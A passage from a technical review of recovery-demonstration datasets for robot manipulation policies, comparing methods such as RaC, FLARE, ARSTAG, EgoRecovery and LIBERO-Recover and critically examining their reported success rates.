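Computing the corrections also removes a chance to notice mistakes. If an expert recovers badly from a disturbance, the robot's movement shows it during the demonstration. A wrong computed correction that nobody has executed may go unnoticed until the trained policy acts on it.

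## Recovery demonstrations for manipulation policies in 2025 and 2026

In DART's walking tasks, a push moved a simulated body slightly off its usual motion, and a small adjustment was often enough to correct it. A robot arm that closes its gripper beside a screw, however, must open the gripper, back away and try again, and if it has knocked the screw over, it may need a different grasp. DART's bed-making demonstrations included such failed grasps on a small scale. Since 2025, several groups have built datasets around task-level failures like these.

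Ordinary demonstrations contain few such recoveries. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, examined a 1% sample of DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in 3.68% of the episodes. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, explain how this scarcity can cause failures. In a smooth demonstration, the arm moves to the object's destination only after it has grasped the object. A policy can therefore learn to judge its progress from the arm's position, and after a missed grasp it may try to "place" an object that it isn't holding.

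### How current policies fare after a failure

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Every test starts from a prepared scene, and the best policies now complete nearly all the tasks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, tested what happens after something goes wrong. They ran six policies on 130 LIBERO tasks and saved the simulator's state when a run failed, which gave them 2,178 new starting points. A model that analyses video then sorted the failures into four levels.

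The table shows the average success of six policies at each level, with equal weight for each policy and each of the four task groups.

| Level | What the robot has to do | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat an action that failed without changing the scene | 33% |
| 2 | Adapt the action to an object that has shifted a little | 22% |
| 3 | Restore an object, such as a displaced bowl, before continuing | 14% |
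| 4 | Clear away something else that now blocks the task | 3% |

The policies mostly did worse at harder levels. One exception was GR00T N1.5 on the tasks that test spatial relations, where it succeeded in 7% of level 1 scenarios and 13% of level 2 scenarios.

These figures probably understate how well the policies recover, because the scenarios come only from runs that failed. The benchmark excludes slips that a policy recovered from by itself. Average success in these runs was only 15 to 38% before the failure, depending on the group of tasks, and fell to between 0.3 and 7% after it. Liu and colleagues observed that policies often repeated an action that had already failed, which could leave the scene in a worse state.

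Recovery success also fell as the number of actions the policies executed between observations rose from 4 to 32. Zhang and colleagues' argument for action chunking concerns small errors that fade by themselves. But after a missed grasp, the robot has to observe that its gripper is empty, and a long chunk delays that observation. Giving the policy an image of the scene as it was at the start of the task raised the average recovery success of OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, from 21% or 23% (the paper's text and table disagree) to 27%.

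Two policies built on video-prediction models had the most consistent recovery rates across tasks, but also some of the lowest success rates. The measure of consistency is one minus the standard deviation of the success rates, so a policy that always fails would get a perfect score.

### RaC: return first, then correct

RaC starts with a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations, which people give by controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation). Hu and colleagues used two robot arms to hang a shirt, seal a container with a lid and pack a burger into a takeaway box. They also used a simulated assembly task. Each task has three to seven subtasks, and a failure in one usually prevents the robot from completing the next.

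A round of data collection works as follows:

1. The latest policy runs while a person watches, holding a virtual-reality controller.
2. When a failure seems imminent, the person presses a button and takes control.
3. The person moves the robot back to a state like those in the earlier part of the ordinary demonstrations. A heat map on the camera image shows where the grippers usually were in those demonstrations.
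4. The person completes the current subtask, and the run ends.
5. The person's actions join the training data. The policy's own actions join them only if it completed the whole task without help.
6. A new policy trains on all the data so far.

Hu and colleagues call step 3 the recovery and step 4 the correction. They compare RaC with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person decides when to take over. People using HG-DAgger tend to continue the task from wherever the robot is. If a hanger has missed the collar of the shirt, for example, they may try to work it in from an awkward angle. With RaC, they back the hanger out and insert it again.

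Hu and colleagues argue that backing out is worth copying, even though it undoes some progress, because it is easier to learn than inserting the hanger into the collar. It is easier because the robot can start again from many different positions, while only a few precise movements get the hanger in.

An invented example shows how much retries could be worth. Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of its attempts at a subtask and, after a failed attempt, returns to a usable starting state 90% of the time. If it can try as often as it needs to, it completes the subtask with a probability of

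0.6 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 94%.

Over five such subtasks, the chance of completing the whole task rises from 8% to 72%, assuming the attempts are independent. Retrying does not help if the robot misjudges the collar's position in the same way every time.

#### What the scaling experiments found

After six rounds, with about five hours of data, the policy hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. ALOHA Unleashed, an earlier system, had reached 75% on a similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimated at about 89 hours by assuming one minute per demonstration. GR-3, another earlier system, had reached about 64% with 116 hours of data. Hu and colleagues estimated that success rate by measuring the bars in a diagram.

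The claim that RaC needs a tenth of the data comes from these comparisons between different robots and laboratories. On their own robots, Hu and colleagues found RaC at least twice as data-efficient as collecting additional ordinary demonstrations, but they had the resources to test this only on the shirt task. RaC also consistently did better than HG-DAgger. The data budget excludes runs that the policy completed without help, although someone had to watch those too.

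Hu and colleagues also report that policies with more recoveries in their successful runs had higher success rates, and they compare this to language models that solve more problems when they reason for longer. The relationship is roughly linear, but the policies come from successive rounds of training. Later policies had more data of every kind, so they may have improved at both the task and recovery. A clearer test would limit how many times a single policy can retry.

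Hu and colleagues tested the two rules for interventions on the simulated task. Without the requirement to return to a familiar state, people recorded three to ten frames of correction for every frame of recovery, and the share of recovery fell sharply in later rounds. With the requirement, the ratio of correction to recovery stayed between one and two. The second rule, ending the run after each intervention, gave better policies than letting the run continue. Hu and colleagues suspect that when a run continues after human help, it reaches later subtasks in states the policy would not have produced by itself.

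### Failures produced in simulation

RaC needs a person to watch the robot and wait for it to fail. In simulation, software can cause the failure and a program can demonstrate the recovery. *ARSTAG* (Li, Zhang and Liu, 2026) used language-model agents to build a simulated scene from one photograph and a written instruction. Its expert demonstrator is a program with access to the exact position of every object.

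To produce recovery data, the software either knocks the arm aside on its way to the object or shifts and tilts the planned grasp so that the gripper misses. It can also move the object afterwards. The expert then replans from the resulting state. The recording contains only what the expert does after the disturbance, and the software keeps it only if the expert completes the task.

DART, by contrast, also records the disturbed part. Discarding unsuccessful continuations protects the policy from bad examples, but it leaves the data without recoveries from the failures that the expert finds hardest.

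Li and colleagues generated 1,000 demonstrations for each of seven tasks and tested the trained policies on a real two-armed robot, with 40 trials per task. Average success was 74.6% for π0.5, a vision-language-action model that they fine-tuned on the simulated data, and 66.8% for a diffusion policy trained from scratch. To find out what the disturbances contributed, they trained another diffusion policy to grasp a screw without them and compared the two in simulation, over 40 arrangements per test:

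| Test | Trained with disturbances | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Disturbances within the training range | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Missed grasp, after which the object moves | 75% | 40% |

The difference after a missed grasp, 30 successes against 16, is too large to be due to chance alone. But the researchers also removed random control delays from the second policy's training data, so the recovery examples may not explain the whole difference. Even without recovery examples, the second policy grasped the screw again in 40% of the tests. It had trained on screws in many positions, which may be why it could sometimes go back for one that had moved.

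*FLARE* starts from ten human demonstrations per task. Software cuts each one into segments, such as grasping a mug and placing it, and adapts the segments to new object positions, much as IntervenGen does with human corrections. Before each segment, it inserts a random movement of up to 0.5 m and 45°, followed by a "bridging" movement that brings the gripper back to where the segment starts. The policy trains on the bridging movements and the segments, but not on the random movements. In the resulting 500 demonstrations per task, the arm returns to the start of each segment from many different poses.

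The software calculates the bridging movement by interpolating between two poses, without a motion planner, so the movement can pass through an obstacle, as can the returns in Ma and colleagues' velocity field. Zhao and colleagues accept this because they expect the benefit of variety to outweigh the harm from a few invalid examples. In their tests, larger random movements made valid demonstrations harder to generate. The policies improved as the movements grew to a certain size, then got worse beyond it.

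Over nine simulated tasks with 50 trials each, average success was 84.0% with FLARE and 72.2% with π0.5 alone. FLARE also includes separate policies for putting objects back in place, but these contributed less than the bridging data. On the four tasks where Zhao and colleagues tested both parts, π0.5 alone averaged 60.5%, adding the bridging data raised this to 70%, and adding the separate policies raised it to 73.5%. On a real arm, FLARE raised success from 62.5% to 75% for stacking three blocks and from 45% to 55% for inserting a U-shaped block. With 40 trials per task, those gains are five and four trials, so they could be due to chance.

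### Recoveries demonstrated by hand

*EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded people performing recoveries with their own hands, using cameras on their heads and wrists. A person set up a failure, such as a brush that had missed its tube, recorded a short correction and moved on to the next failure. This produced an average of 517 usable recoveries per hour, compared with 49 by teleoperation. Both rates include time spent on setup, resets and discarded attempts.

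The tenfold speed advantage comes mostly from not having to operate a robot, since ordinary demonstrations were also about eight times faster to record by hand. A recovery performed by hand is less useful for training the robot than one recorded on the robot, because a hand moves and grips differently.

Ge and colleagues therefore use the human recordings to teach the timing and size of a correction, but not its direction. Software takes the next 8% of a recording, scales the movement to allow for the difference between hand and robot, and summarises its size over time in four numbers. One part of the policy learns to predict this summary, c, from both human and robot recordings. Another part, the gate, predicts the probability p that the robot currently needs to recover. The policy then adjusts the features H from which it calculates the robot's action:

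adjusted H = H + p × (H × Γ(c) + B(c)),

where Γ and B are learned functions and H × Γ(c) multiplies the two lists number by number. When p is close to 0, the features stay as they were. The directions and contact forces have to come from recoveries recorded on the robot.

The researchers tested the policies on four tabletop tasks, with 20 runs per task from normal starting positions and 20 from failures:

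| Training data | Success from a normal start | Success from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot demonstrations | 38% | 0% |
| The same + 300 human recoveries | 43% | 9% |
| The same 50 + 50 robot recoveries | 56% | 53% |
| Both robot sets + 300 ordinary human demonstrations | 64% | 65% |
| Both robot sets + 300 human recoveries, simply mixed | 71% | 71% |
| Both robot sets + 300 human recoveries, with EgoRecovery | 80% | 85% |

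Human recoveries helped considerably when the data also included robot recoveries but had little effect without them, so collecting ten times as many examples does not teach the robot ten times as much. EgoRecovery made better use of the human recoveries than simple mixing did. Ge and colleagues trained each policy only once, so some of the differences may come from randomness in training. The tests also used the same types of failure as the training data.

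### Three ways recovery data can do harm

All these datasets include behaviour that would be wrong in an ordinary run, such as moving away from an object the robot is supposed to grasp. The main risks are that the policy copies the mistake that came before a recovery, recovers when nothing is wrong, or has too few ordinary examples to learn the task well.

#### Copying the mistake

If half of the demonstrations contained a deliberate missed grasp, a policy that copied them faithfully would miss its first grasp half the time. All four methods therefore leave the mistake out of the training data. RaC discards the policy's actions before a takeover, ARSTAG and FLARE discard the disturbance, and EgoRecovery starts recording after the failure.

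None of the four papers compares training on trimmed and untrimmed recordings, so they do not show how much harm the mistakes would do. The closest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' HalfCheetah test, which showed the harm of copying disturbed actions, but the noise in that test affected every step. A single missed grasp before a long, correct recovery might do less damage, or the policy might learn the missed grasp as a normal part of the task.

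The evidence about where a recovery should end is better. EgoRecovery normally trains its four-number summary only on the part of each recording that an annotator has marked as recovery. When Ge and colleagues removed this restriction, the success rate fell from 85% to 55% starting from failures, and from 80% to 75% from normal starts. RaC also trims its data by ending each run early, which improved the policies in simulation.

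#### Recovering when nothing is wrong

The recovery gate in EgoRecovery is meant to prevent unnecessary recoveries. Ge and colleagues tested what happens without it, along with other changes to the policy:

| Version | Success from a normal start | Success from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full EgoRecovery | 80% | 85% |
| Recovery signal always on | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery signal set to zero during the test | 80% | 65% |
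| Same data, simply mixed | 71% | 71% |

Leaving the signal on lowered success from normal starts by ten percentage points, while setting it to zero did not affect it. This is the most direct evidence in these papers that recovery training can interfere with ordinary behaviour, but the drop amounts to 8 runs out of 80 and could be due to chance. The researchers also did not count unnecessary recoveries, so the robot may have failed in some other way.

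Even with the signal always on, the policy did much better from normal starts than the one trained on only the 50 ordinary robot demonstrations. Ungated recovery data can therefore help, although gating them helps more.

Ge and colleagues also checked when the gate switches off. In all 30 brush-task recordings they examined, it switched off within one frame of the point the annotator had marked. But every recording starts with a recovery, and a simple model given only the elapsed time was nearly as accurate. This check can't show how often the gate switches on by mistake during an ordinary run.

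#### Crowding out ordinary examples

In a dataset of fixed size, every recovery takes the place of an ordinary demonstration. The experiments rarely test the effect of this replacement, because researchers usually keep all the ordinary demonstrations and add recoveries to them. In the EgoRecovery tests, for example, every policy had the same 50 ordinary robot demonstrations, and success from normal starts rose as the researchers added recoveries. The comparison does not show how replacing some of the 50 with recoveries would have affected success.

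Ge and colleagues did vary the balance between human and robot recoveries at a constant collection cost, counting ten human recoveries as one robot recovery:

| Robot recoveries | Human recoveries | Success from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 60% |
| 70 | 100 | 70% |
| 60 | 200 | 76% |
| 50 | 300 | 85% |
| 40 | 400 | 78% |
| 30 | 500 | 73% |
| 20 | 600 | 75% |

Replacing some of the 80 robot recoveries with human ones helped, but replacing more than 30 brought no further gain. The measured decline beyond 30 is uncertain because each figure comes from only 80 runs. The paper reports no results from normal starts for this test, so the mix of human and robot recoveries that works best for recovery may not be best for ordinary use.

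*LIBERO-Recover* reports the clearest negative result. Four people recorded 3,184 recoveries from 413 failure scenarios. Liu and colleagues trained two policies on these recoveries and the original LIBERO data, and excluded the 413 scenarios from the final test.

| Policy | Ordinary tasks, before → after | Recovery scenarios, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 86.5% → 87.2% | 17.8% → 21.2% |
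| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% → 96.6% | 23.0% → 25.4% |

Both policies recovered more often from the benchmark's failures, but their success on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Liu and colleagues conclude that the policies did not learn to recover from the errors they make in ordinary runs.

This conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. GR00T N1.5 failed in 13.5% of ordinary runs. If those failures resembled the benchmark's scenarios, recovering from an extra 3.4% of them would raise overall success by only about half a percentage point. The actual increase was 0.7 points. OpenVLA-OFT had even less room to improve, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit.

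Its average hides a decline from 94.5% to 91.6% on LIBERO-100, the largest group of tasks. GR00T N1.5 lost 1.5 points on another group. These declines could have occurred because recoveries displaced ordinary examples in the training data, or because of differences between training runs.

ARSTAG's screw test found no such drop in performance, since both policies succeeded in 82.5% of the undisturbed tests. The same experiment shows that extra variety can lower success. Removing random backgrounds or random table geometry from the training data raised success under fixed conditions from 72.5% to 87.5%, but made the policy much less robust when those conditions changed. FLARE's results with very large random movements fit this pattern. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a limited number of demonstrations could not cover so much variety.

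### Separate recovery policies and rewinding

Another option is to leave the ordinary policy unchanged and switch to a separate recovery behaviour when it fails. FLARE does this for objects that have fallen over or got stuck. Each recovery has its own small set of additional weights, trained on 20 human demonstrations that software expands to 500. A vision-language model monitors the robot, activates the right set and then returns control to the ordinary policy. This avoids mixing conflicting behaviours in one set of weights, but success depends on the monitor and on how difficult the recovery is. When people rather than the monitor chose the recovery, average success on four tasks rose from 73.5% to 80.5%. The robot could reset the lid of a coffee machine in 84% of trials but a fallen coffee pod in only 24%. A simpler approach is to rewind the robot to an earlier pose so that it can try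 again. *Rewind-IL*, by Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026), belongs to this line of work and combines failure detection during a run with what its title calls "state respawning". Rewinding can undo a bad approach, but it does not put a fallen cup upright.

### Force, damage and collisions

The main results of all five papers are success rates or the number of subtasks completed, with no separate figures for force, damage or collisions. Hu and colleagues mention one simulated run, counted as a success, in which a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations pressed with excessive force until the part went in. Ge and colleagues treat a run as a failure if the robot knocks over the tube or displaces the target, but do not report how often this happened. Liu and colleagues cite a separate benchmark, LIBERO-Safety, for unwanted interactions, but do not report such interactions in their own recovery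 tests.

These measurements matter more for robots that retry, because each attempt is another chance to hit or break something. In the five-subtask example, a robot without retries averages 2.3 attempts per run, since it usually fails early, while a robot with retries averages 6.9. If every attempt carries the same small risk of damage, retries triple the expected damage per run. But they also reduce the number of attempts per completed task from about 30 to fewer than 10. Which robot is safer therefore depends on whether one counts damage per run or per completed task, and on whether a second attempt at a fallen or jammed object is riskier than the first.
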